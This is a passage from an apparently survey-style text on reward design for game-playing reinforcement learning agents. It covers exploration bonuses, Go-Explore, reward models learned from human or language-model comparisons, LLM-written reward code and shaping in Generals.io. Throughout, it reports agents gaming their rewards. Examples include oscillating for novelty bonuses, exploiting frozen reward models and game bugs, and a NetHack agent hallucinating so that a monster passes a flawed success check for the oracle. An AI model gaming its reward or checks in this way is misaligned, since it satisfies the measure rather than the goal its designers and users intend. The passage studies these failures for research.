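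## The case for leaving the reward alone and improving exploration

In many games, the original reward is sound but hard to find. Supporters of the fourth view would leave it alone and improve the agent's search for it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. A reward for arriving is simple to define but sparse. Rewarding the robot for getting closer provides denser feedback, but it may lead the robot into a dead end or teach it to knock over furniture on the way. A robot that explored thoroughly would find the machine with the sparse reward alone, so its designers would not need to write a dense one.

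### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test of this view is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and ropes, dodges skulls and collects keys to open doors. The first level has 24 rooms. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports that just reaching the key in the first room takes about 70 decisions.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds this key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Nearly all its games therefore end without a point. DQN learned to play many other Atari games well in 2015, but it made no meaningful progress on this one and could not reliably leave the first room.

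Burda and colleagues add that exploration may not be the only problem, because even random play finds the key eventually. Some later algorithms averaged about 2,500 points without a special exploration method, compared with 4,753 for the average human.

### Counting visits

The simplest aid is a count-based exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. The learner receives

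r = e + i, with i = 1/√n

where e is the game's own reward and n is the number of visits to the state so far, including this one. Some researchers use 1/n, which shrinks faster.

Suppose an agent can enter a room on the left for the 100th time or a room on the right for the fourth time. The bonuses are 1/√100 = 0.1 and 1/√4 = 0.5, so it goes right. Suppose the left room also contains a coin worth 0.3 on every visit. Going left is then worth 0.4 in total, and the next visits to the right room are worth 0.50, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.38. If the agent considers only the immediate total, it goes right three times and then goes left for the coin. The purpose of exploration is to draw the agent away from a known reward for a while, and the bonus does this before it fades.

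In the corridor with 20 junctions, a bonus for reaching new junctions guides the agent towards the exit, just as the reward of 0.05 for each correct turn does, but the designers don't have to decide what counts as progress.

Counting visits fails in games with images, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Pseudo-counts solve this by estimating how familiar a screen is from its similarity to earlier ones. In 2016, DQN with a pseudo-count bonus explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and had a best score of 6,600.

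### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, measures familiarity with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x) that mean nothing in themselves. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

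i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f̂(x) is the predictor's output. The predictor is accurate on screens that resemble its training data and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so the bonus is high in new places and falls as the agent gets to know them. The researchers also divide the bonus by a running standard deviation, to keep its scale steady.

The agent estimates the value of future points and future bonuses separately. The estimate for points stops when the game ends, but the estimate for bonuses continues into the next game, so the agent will try a dangerous jump that might reveal a new room. If the estimate for points also continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, end the game deliberately and repeat.

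Agents that received only the bonus, and none of the game's points, consistently found more than half the rooms. Agents that received both averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same algorithm (PPO) without a bonus. In one run the agent visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, scoring 17,500. But agents using RND found no positive reward in Pitfall!, another Atari game with very rare rewards.

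RND also did poorly when the benefit of a decision came much later. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys instead of using them for immediate reward on doors that are easier to find. The bonus for reaching the last room was too small to encourage this, so the agent saved its keys only rarely and by accident.

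### Agents that chase the bonus

An exploration bonus is an added reward, and in its usual form it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. One well-known danger is the "noisy TV" problem. If an agent earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next screen, a television showing random static can keep it watching forever, because the static never becomes predictable.

Burda and colleagues saw the same thing in Montezuma's Revenge when they replaced the RND bonus with one for errors in predicting features of the next screen, and left the rest of the method unchanged. The agent learned to walk back and forth between two rooms, and its average score was only 400. Their version of the game used "sticky actions", meaning it sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent chose. An agent near the boundary between the rooms therefore couldn't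 predict which room it would be in next, so it kept earning the bonus.

RND avoids this trap because its predictor only has to describe the current screen, and the correct output for a given screen never changes. But a supply of new screens can still distract the agent. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested RND in a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. In each episode, red dots appeared at random places in the corridor, so there was always a new arrangement to see. Over five runs, agents with the RND bonus did worse than agents trained on the goal's reward alone.

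RND agents also sought out danger. Once they had collected all the points they could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, they often jumped back and forth over a rolling skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed novel because they are hard to get into and therefore rare in the agents' experience.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards the agent for improvements in its predictions instead of for errors. Watching static earns the agent nothing because its predictions of static never improve. On Montezuma's Revenge, this agent began to score within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. Burda and colleagues had considered such methods but thought they would take too much computation at scale.

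### Bonuses across Atari games

Montezuma's Revenge is an unusually favourable test for exploration bonuses, because agents without them score so little. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonuses on a wider range of Atari games. Earlier studies had often changed the learning algorithm along with the bonus, so this one used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with every bonus.

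The newer bonuses did not significantly improve performance on Montezuma's Revenge or the other games known to be hard to explore. On easier games, bonuses could reduce the score, sometimes below that of ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes its preferred action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Much of the progress researchers had credited to better bonuses may therefore have come from other changes.

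Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with PPO on 61 games. An agent with the RND bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring one without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52. But the effect varied widely between games. The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge and did considerable harm in James Bond, so a designer with a new game can't easily tell in advance whether to use it.

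### Limiting the harm

Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the bonus by several small weights on a selection of games, and found none that worked well on all of them. Their method, EIPO, adjusts the balance between the bonus and the task reward during training, and requires an agent that receives the bonus to earn as much task reward as the best agent that doesn't.

EIPO trains two policies, one on the task reward alone and one on a mixture,

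(1 + α) · r_task + r_bonus

With α at 0, a unit of task reward counts as much as a unit of bonus, and with α at 3 it counts four times as much. The algorithm repeatedly compares how much task reward the two policies earn. If the mixed policy earns less, α rises and the bonus matters less, and if it earns more, α falls. Before either policy has found any task reward, their earnings are equal and the mixed policy is free to explore.

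With EIPO, the probability of outscoring an agent without a bonus rose from 0.49 to 0.65. On the games where the RND bonus already helped, EIPO did about as well as RND. But the constraint is only approximate, because nobody knows the highest possible task reward in advance. The algorithm has to use the task-only policy it has trained so far instead, and that policy may be poor. Preliminary results with a different kind of bonus were less consistent.

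To guarantee that exploration bonuses would not change the best policy, Forbes and colleagues designed a method that gives the bonuses as usual until the last step of an episode, then subtracts them all, with an adjustment for discounting. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a three-step episode gives bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps. The deduction on the third step is 1/0.9² + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses total 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 and the deduction is 0.9² × 1.79 = 1.45, so they cancel. The researchers proved that the method works provided that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. Count-based bonuses and RND meet this condition.

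The deduction comes late on purpose, because an agent that immediately learned that bonuses add nothing in the long run would ignore them. But the delay can make the deduction very large. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 640-step episode leads to a deduction of about 615 at the end. The agent may then learn to avoid the places where episodes end, which in many games include the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that the final deduction is close to zero on average.

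They compared the methods in a small grid game where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Each visit to a square earned a bonus that shrank with the number of visits in that episode. These are the results for the setting in which the bonus most often changed the best policy:

| Reward | Training steps needed | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised bonus, taken back at the end | 1.26 million | 51 |
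| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62 |
| Bonus taken back without normalising | never learned | – |
| No bonus | never learned | – |

With the ordinary bonus, the agent reached the goal but kept taking detours. But in the easiest of the three settings, the ordinary bonus worked faster than the normalised one, taking 1.46 million steps rather than 1.67 million. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in a simple game the agent may learn too soon that the bonuses are worth nothing. In a much longer grid with a cliff along one side, no method produced a stable policy in the time allowed.

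In *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), Lidayan, Dennis and Russell analyse exploration bonuses and shaping rewards together using a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a model whose state includes both the agent's situation in the game and what it has learned so far. A potential can then depend on the agent's knowledge. According to Bahrpeyma, their guarantee for ordinary reinforcement learning covers bounded, monotone potentials. The number of rooms the agent has discovered qualifies, since it never falls and cannot exceed the number of rooms in the game. A potential based on surprise does not qualify, because static on a screen can raise it repeatedly.

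### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that exploration often fails for two reasons that a better bonus doesn't remove. The first is detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising area before it has finished exploring it, which can happen when the bonuses on the way there have faded. The second is derailment, in which the agent's random actions stop it from getting back to such an area. An agent that acts at random on one step in 20 has only about a 3 per cent chance of completing the 70 decisions to the first key without a random action.

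Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return there directly, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Shrink each new screen to a coarse image, and treat all screens with the same coarse image as one place, or "cell".
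5. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent has found a better route to a known cell, with a higher score or fewer steps, replace the old one.

This search produces sequences of actions, not a policy, and the sequences fail if the game behaves slightly differently. A second phase therefore trains a policy with sticky actions. Training starts near the end of a successful sequence, and the starting point gradually moves back, like the curriculum that starts at junction 20 of the corridor. Novelty guides the search but isn't part of the reward the policy learns from.

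Go-Explore scored an average of 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge and beat the average human on all 11 hard games the researchers chose. When they defined the cells by room, position, level and keys instead of coarse images, the average on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. The researchers put this knowledge of the game into the search, whereas a designer following the second view would have put it into the reward.

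An experiment with a simulated robot arm compared Go-Explore with bonuses more directly. The arm had to place an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for succeeding. An agent with a count-based bonus, using the same cells as Go-Explore, found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used in its search. The agent earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. The policies trained from Go-Explore's sequences succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

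Go-Explore's main drawback is that its fastest version needs a game that can save and restore its state. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version without this requirement, which uses a trained policy to return to places it has already visited.

### Where the game stands now

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) drop the archive in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. They run 128 copies of the game in four groups, and each copy holds a random action for a short stretch. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the state of the surviving copy in its group with the highest score. If several are tied, it restarts from the one whose screen has the largest RND error. When the researchers chose survivors at random instead, the search didn't complete the first level. Novelty was therefore necessary, even though no agent received a reward for it.

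The search took up to 400 million frames per run on Montezuma's Revenge, and training a policy from the results took another 15 to 20 billion. The table compares the average score with that of earlier methods.

| Method | Average score | Restores saved states in training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | no |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,700 | no |
| Average human | 4,753 | – |
| RND | 8,152 | no |
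| Go-Explore, coarse images | 43,791 | yes |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | yes |
| Go-Explore, knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | yes |

Even in this research, the game's own reward had flaws that needed working around, since a more powerful search is also better at finding them. Mhammedi and Cohan discovered a bug in one room that lets the player exchange a key for points, collect the key again when it reappears, and repeat this forever. They made the search treat the exchange as a death. In a treasure room, a known trick lets the player earn 1,000 points any number of times, so the researchers discarded any test game with 30 such rewards in a row.

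Agents that cannot restore saved states are still far behind. Lintunen and Machado trained Wayfarer on a single, continuous stream of play. It learns skills such as crossing a room or descending a ladder from internal rewards for moving between parts of the game that are far apart in time. A separate network learns when to use each skill from the game's reward alone. With skills learned in the first room, it can reach the key in a handful of decisions instead of about 70.

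On ten hard Atari games, Wayfarer did better than earlier agents of its kind. But its average score was only 0.54 on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1, and in Pitfall! neither it nor any other agent in the comparison scored above zero.

### Necessary steps that earn nothing

Some tasks require a step that has no reward of its own. Molinghen and Lenaerts studied this in their game where teammates block lasers for each other. Four agents earn 1 for each gem they collect and for reaching the exit, and lose 1 if a laser kills them. The agents must cross lasers to succeed, but they earn nothing for crossing them.

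The researchers call this "zero-incentive dynamics". In their network of states and moves, a bottleneck is a smallest set of moves whose removal would cut the start off from the goal. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its moves earns more than the base reward.

They trained five algorithms on a map with three lasers, running each 16 times. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, were designed to identify useful subgoals and guide the agents towards them. Neither did better than VDN, a simpler method for teams that was already known to fail on this map. When they removed the zero-incentive dynamics, MASER and HAVEN completed the task.

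Molinghen and Lenaerts suggest that both methods can only use subgoals that carry a reward. MASER, for instance, picks subgoals by their expected return, and crossing a laser has no visible effect on the return until the team also reaches the exit. This is evidence against the idea that an algorithm can work out the intermediate steps from a sparse reward. It is weaker evidence against exploration in general, because the experiment didn't include RND or Go-Explore, which could have treated the far side of a laser as somewhere new.

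## The case for learning the reward or having a language model write it

Better exploration helps only if the game already rewards what the designers want. GT Sophy's designers had no such reward for clean driving, and they could not write rules that assigned blame correctly in every case, though human stewards assign blame routinely.

Supporters of the fifth view argue that people find it easier to recognise good play than to write a formula for it. They want the reward to come from people's judgements, or from a language model that has learned from human writing what good play looks like. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, aimed at tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but may be unable to demonstrate it. They used 900 human judgements, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips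 without having to define a backflip in code.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In this method, the agent learns from the predictions of a second neural network, the reward model. While the agent trains, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of its play and picks the clip in which better things happen. The person can also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The reward model learns to predict these choices. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

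If R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B, the model's probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Training minimises the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, this loss is 0.31, and training changes the model a little. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the model more, raising its rewards for what happened in B and lowering those for what happened in A.

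People sometimes press the wrong key, so the researchers assumed that one choice in ten is random and replaced P with 0.9P + 0.05. If the model gives A a total 10 higher than B and the person picks B by mistake, the loss is about 3 instead of 10, so the mistake affects training less.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding 1 to the predicted reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so the comparisons can't determine whether an ordinary step should be worth 0 or 1. In a game of varying length, that choice could decide whether the agent stalls, as in the example of 2r + 1. Christiano and colleagues set the average predicted reward to zero. They also hid the ends of games from the agent, because an ending reveals information about the task. The agent therefore learned as if each game went on forever, where a constant shift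 does no harm.

### Enduro and Pong

The researchers tested the method on seven Atari games with the on-screen score blacked out. For each game, people made about 5,500 comparisons, which took around five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The researchers also trained some agents with a simulated judge that always picked the clip with more points, and others directly on the score.

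Agents trained on simulated judgements matched or nearly matched those trained on the game score in BeamRider and Pong, but never in Breakout or Space Invaders. Human judgements usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Enduro was the exception. The player in this racing game has to overtake other cars, which an agent acting at random seldom manages, so the agent trained on the score with A2C learned little. The human judges tended to prefer clips in which the agent got closer to passing a car. Their choices amounted to a dense reward, and the agent trained on them outscored the one trained on the score.

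This was a single training run, and the advantage depended on the learning algorithm. DQN trained on the score did about as well as the agent with human judges. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later reported that a version of DQN with a simulated judge scored 1,600 points in Enduro, whereas the A2C agent with a simulated judge had scored 0. The human judges had helped a learner that explored poorly, as a good hand-written bonus would also do.

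People could also ask for behaviour that the score does not reward. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to keep level with the other cars in Enduro instead of passing them.

In a variant of the Pong experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The comparisons came from a simulated judge that made no mistakes, but the reward model had learned only from the play of untrained agents, so it captured just part of the true reward. Once the agent had improved, the model was scoring situations unlike any in its training data.

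### Exploited reward models

Ibarz and colleagues studied this problem in nine Atari games. Their agents first imitated an expert's recorded play and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

New agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the model was still changing, although a finished model might seem easier to learn from. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose during training while their true score plummeted, because they had found behaviour that the model scored too highly.

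Comparisons leave gaps of this kind because they carry little information about how much better one clip is than another. A judge gives the same answer when choosing between 10 and 11 points as between 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference only if it also sees clips with amounts in between. An agent trained on such a model may have the same trouble as one with clipped rewards. In Seaquest, where the player shoots enemies and rescues divers, the comparisons did not show how much more a full rescue is worth. The agent scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true score. The researchers had also hidden the ends of games, which contributed to the low score by reducing the penalty for running out of air.

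The reward models were also less accurate over short stretches of play than over long ones. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that agents exploited rewards that the models gave at slightly the wrong moment.

When the judge kept comparing new clips during training, the researchers saw temporary drops in the score but no lasting exploitation. An agent that found a loophole soon produced clips that showed the exploit. The judge ranked those clips lower, and the reward model learned to give them less reward.

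### A language model as the judge

Human comparisons become expensive when an agent needs to see many different situations. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) replaced the people with Llama 2, a language model from Meta. It used NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon whose layout changes every game. On 10 to 20 per cent of screens, NetHack displays a short message such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!"

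Motif builds its reward in three stages:

1. Llama 2 reads pairs of messages from recorded games and chooses the one that suggests more progress, or neither.
2. A reward model learns from 500,000 such pairs, using the same formula as for human comparisons.
3. A new agent plays NetHack and receives the predicted reward for each message it sees.

The researchers set the reward to zero for messages in the lower half of the ranking and divided the reward for every other message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game. A message worth 1 at first is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. Without this division, agents got stuck in endless loops, because Llama 2 favoured picking up and using equipment that the agents had no action for.

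Agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game, averaged over ten runs, than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both did better still. The score-trained agents hurried down to deeper levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous. Motif's agents fought more, gained experience and survived longer. Llama 2 also favoured events that tend to lead to progress, such as opening a door, so agents were rewarded before they made that progress. In this respect, Motif's reward resembles the ideal potential, which predicts later success.

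Several things complicate the comparison with the score. Motif's recorded games came from agents that had trained on the score for up to a billion steps, and NetHack's score is a questionable target. The instructions to Llama 2 also contained hints about what to value. Without them, Motif's agents still played well, but not as well.

In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) objected that collecting varied games in advance often requires a good reward. In their system, ONI, a smaller Llama model labels messages from the agent's own play during training. The model labelled about 810,000 messages over 2 billion steps. ONI matched Motif on several hard NetHack tasks without any recorded games.

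### The agent that hallucinated its target

Klissarov and colleagues also had their agents look for the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The game gave a reward of 50 for standing near the oracle and nothing before that. Nobody had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent that received Motif's reward as well as the task's own succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

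The researchers watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed and ate the mold and began to hallucinate, which makes other monsters appear on the screen as random characters. It then stayed close to a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle. The success check tested only the character on the screen, so it counted the task as complete.

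Agents trained on the task's reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that cause no trouble separately produce unwanted behaviour when combined. The test for success was flawed, and Motif's reward taught the agent the survival skills it needed to exploit the flaw. A hand-written reward that taught survival might have led to the same behaviour.

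The researchers then changed the test so that success didn't count during a hallucination. The agent still found the oracle, though less often. In another experiment, they kept the faulty test and reworded the instructions to Llama 2, intending to keep the same meaning. The resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximise the score, so a designer who tested the instructions only on that task would have missed the rewording's effect.

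### Having a language model write the code

A language model can also write the reward function as a program, which designers can read and edit. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, did this for simulated robots with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Eureka works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the state and the actions.
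2. It writes 16 different reward functions.
3. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each function that runs without errors.
4. A "fitness function" supplied by the designers, such as the share of successful attempts, measures how well each agent does the task.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a summary of how each of its terms and the fitness changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

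For instance, if the summary showed that a term had hardly changed, GPT-4 might rescale or replace it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the fitness, without the values of the separate terms, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

Eureka repeated the cycle five times and restarted the search five times, so a single task could require training up to 400 agents. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, even though the training settings were chosen to suit the experts' rewards. None of the tasks was a game, and the method needs a simulator fast enough for hundreds of training runs.

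*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to Minecraft, a game in which players explore and dig for materials. GPT-4 wrote the reward function and checked the code for mistakes, such as a penalty for touching "magma" in a game that calls it "lava". It also read records of failed attempts and suggested changes.

The agent had to find diamond ore underground. GPT-4's first reward encouraged movement, so the agent moved back and forth to collect it. GPT-4 rewrote the reward to favour places the agent hadn't visited. The agent then kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent started looking straight up or down, where it couldn't see the lava but couldn't explore either. GPT-4 restricted the viewing angle, and the agent learned to turn away from lava and keep searching.

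The researchers had tried to prevent side effects by letting GPT-4 choose only the sign of each reward. Reaching the goal was worth 1, and a step in the right direction was worth 0.1. But at their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that collects 0.1 on every step forever has a return of 10, ten times the reward for the goal. Keeping the step rewards small therefore couldn't prevent behaviour such as moving back and forth.

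All the agents in the table except the first received further training after learning to imitate recorded play. MineCLIP is a model that rewards the agent when the screen matches a written description of the task.

| Reward | Finds diamond ore | Reaches a tree | Reaches a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Success only | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| Curiosity bonus | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
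| MineCLIP | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| Code by GPT-4, revised | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

The revisions were essential. With GPT-4's first version of the reward, without the critic or the analyst, the agent found diamond ore in 35.1 per cent of attempts, less often than before it received any reward.

Later researchers have tried to make the method more efficient or more dependable. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), researchers at the games company Electronic Arts and elsewhere kept the terms of a racing reward and had a language model adjust only their weights after each round of training. They wanted a quick way to retune an agent when a game's content changes. The final agent succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts and took 855 steps per lap, compared with 94 per cent and 850 steps for an agent whose weights were tuned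 by a human expert.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises Eureka and similar methods for treating a task as a whole, which leads to complicated reward functions that often need human feedback or a long search. It proposes dividing the task into short, simple subtasks. Zheng and colleagues note that reward code needs access to the game's internal variables, and that it is unclear how such code could judge images or free text the way Motif's reward model judges messages.

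### Whether the judge can be corrected

Critics reply that designers who use a judge still have to specify the goal, because they must decide what the judge should prefer. The NetHack instructions in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) tell the language model to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters or collecting gold. A designer could have put the same list in a hand-written reward. When Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 to prefer agents that fight, their agents killed 150 per cent more monsters, but the reward also began to favour attacking the player's own pet. Eureka also needs a fitness function, so its designers must already be able to measure success.

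Human judges can also prefer the wrong things. In Ibarz and colleagues' Pong and Breakout experiments, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by missing the ball, because play then restarted with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalised deaths, which the score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. Judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped agents in repetitive movements. Sutton and Barto warned of these errors when they argued against rewarding sub-goals, and here they occurred even though nobody had written a reward formula.

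Supporters answer that designers can correct a reward model during training, whereas a fixed formula keeps its errors. Their best evidence is that lasting exploitation in the Atari experiments occurred only with frozen reward models. Ma and colleagues give an example in which the fitness function itself missed what people wanted. They taught a simulated humanoid to run using a person's descriptions of what was wrong with its gait. It ran slightly slower than the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

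The Atari results support only part of this answer. The human judges in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge compared new clips about every six hours throughout training, and the agents still learned the wrong priorities. New comparisons correct a reward model that mispredicts the judge's preferences, but not a judge who values the wrong things. The researchers could identify the judges' mistakes because Atari games have a score to check against.

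A judge also has to see enough of the game to notice a problem. Christiano and colleagues told their judges to consider only what happened in the clip. In the boat race, a two-second clip of the boat hitting targets could easily look better than one of it sailing towards the finish. In Minecraft, GPT-4 likewise read only the last 32 frames of each failed attempt, which Li and colleagues acknowledge are too few to show that an agent keeps circling a pool of lava or never explores anywhere new.

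## Dense and sparse rewards compared on the same task

OpenAI Five learned from many hand-written rewards, while AlphaZero learned only from the results of its games. But the two programs played different games and used different algorithms, so researchers can't tell from their success how much either reward contributed. To measure the benefit of shaping, they have to train agents on the same task in the same way and change only the reward. Two studies of the strategy game Generals.io did this, and their results suggest that shaping helps a great deal early in training and perhaps less later.

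### How Generals.io works

Two players start with one base each on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and the first to capture the other's base wins. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and units. On each turn, a player can move units from one cell to a neighbouring cell. When two armies meet, their units cancel one for one and the larger army keeps the cell.

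A base produces a unit every two turns, and each cell of land a player owns produces one every 50 turns. Players can also use 40 to 50 units to capture a neutral castle, which then produces units as fast as a base. Players therefore have to choose between attacking now and capturing land and castles that will give them more units later. A poor choice on turn 50 may not lose the game until hundreds of turns later, which makes it hard to learn from the result.

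### An agent trained with shaping

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a network to imitate human moves, using 16,320 games that each included a highly rated player. They then improved it through self-play, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For another version, they added potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Their potential was

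Φ = 0.3 · land + 0.3 · army + 0.4 · castles

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's total to the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The logarithm makes the measure symmetrical, so having twice the opponent's land and having half of it give values of equal size and opposite sign.

The shaped agent won 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games against the unshaped one. The unshaped agent soon became over-aggressive, spending most of its time gathering an army and launching attacks that experienced players can fend off. The shaped agent built up land and material and avoided unnecessary risks.

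The unshaped agent happened to learn a bad habit even though it was rewarded for winning, which was exactly what the researchers wanted. In self-play, an attack that beats the agent's own recent versions earns a reward of 1, even if a good human defender would have stopped it. Shaping helped by steering the agent towards a different way of winning.

### How large the advantage was

Elo ratings, which chess players use, put win rates on a common scale. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. If one player is rated D points above another, the expected share of wins is

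1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings predict 50 per cent, a lead of 100 points predicts 64 per cent and a lead of 200 predicts 76 per cent. Straka and Schmid also had both agents play the one that only imitated humans. The formula converts the three win rates into leads:

| Match | Win rate of the first agent | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped against unshaped | 71.9% | 163 |
| Unshaped against imitation only | 68.8% | 137 |
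| Shaped against imitation only | 73.6% | 178 |

If a single number could describe an agent's strength, the shaped agent's 163-point lead over the unshaped agent and the unshaped agent's 137-point lead over the imitation agent would add up to 300 points, and the shaped agent would beat the imitation agent in about 85 per cent of games. It won 73.6 per cent, only five percentage points more than the unshaped agent did. Much of the shaped agent's advantage in direct games against the unshaped agent may therefore come from how well it handled that one over-aggressive opponent.

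The study also trained only one agent with each reward. Playing 2,000 games measures a win rate to within about two percentage points, but a second training run with either reward might have produced a noticeably stronger or weaker agent.

### Four training runs for each reward

In 2026, Straka and colleagues trained four agents with shaping and four without. The agents started from random play, with no human games to imitate, and the two groups differed only in the reward. All eight used a curriculum that starts the players' bases close together, so the experiment measures only what shaping adds to a curriculum.

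The potential this time was

Φ = 0.3 · log(a/a′) / log 1.6 + 0.3 · log(l/l′) / log 1.3

where a and l are the agent's army and land, and a′ and l′ are the opponent's. The researchers limited each fraction to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose both players have 40 cells and the agent takes 12 neutral ones. It now has 1.3 times as much land as its opponent, so it earns 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a win. The potential returns to 0 when the game ends and there is no discounting, so in a game that starts level, the shaping rewards add up to 0.

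This potential has no term for castles, and it initially penalises the agent for capturing one. If both players have 150 units and the agent uses 45 to capture a castle, the potential falls by 0.23. The castle takes 90 turns to replace those units. In the 2025 potential, the term for castles offset at least part of this penalty. Both potentials preserve the best policy, but they give a learner different early feedback about whether castles are worth capturing.

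The shaped agents were behind the unshaped ones on average for roughly the first seven hours. The researchers give no reason, but land and army size may matter little when the bases are only a few cells apart and a player can win by walking straight to the other base. The shaped agents then pulled ahead, and after 24 hours of training on one graphics processor (GPU) each, they led by about 150 Elo points on average and won 75 per cent of games against the unshaped agents. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 93 points and the win rate to 65 per cent.

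The average lead at 48 hours came almost entirely from two of the four pairs of runs. Straka and colleagues paired the runs by random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. In two pairs, the shaped agents led their unshaped partners by 219 and 152 points. In the other two, the differences were 2 and −1 points. The best unshaped agent was rated above two of the four shaped ones. With so few pairs and such a wide spread, the average lead has a standard error of about 55 points. The results are compatible with either a disappearing lead or one that has hardly changed since the first day.

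### Seven days on wins and losses alone

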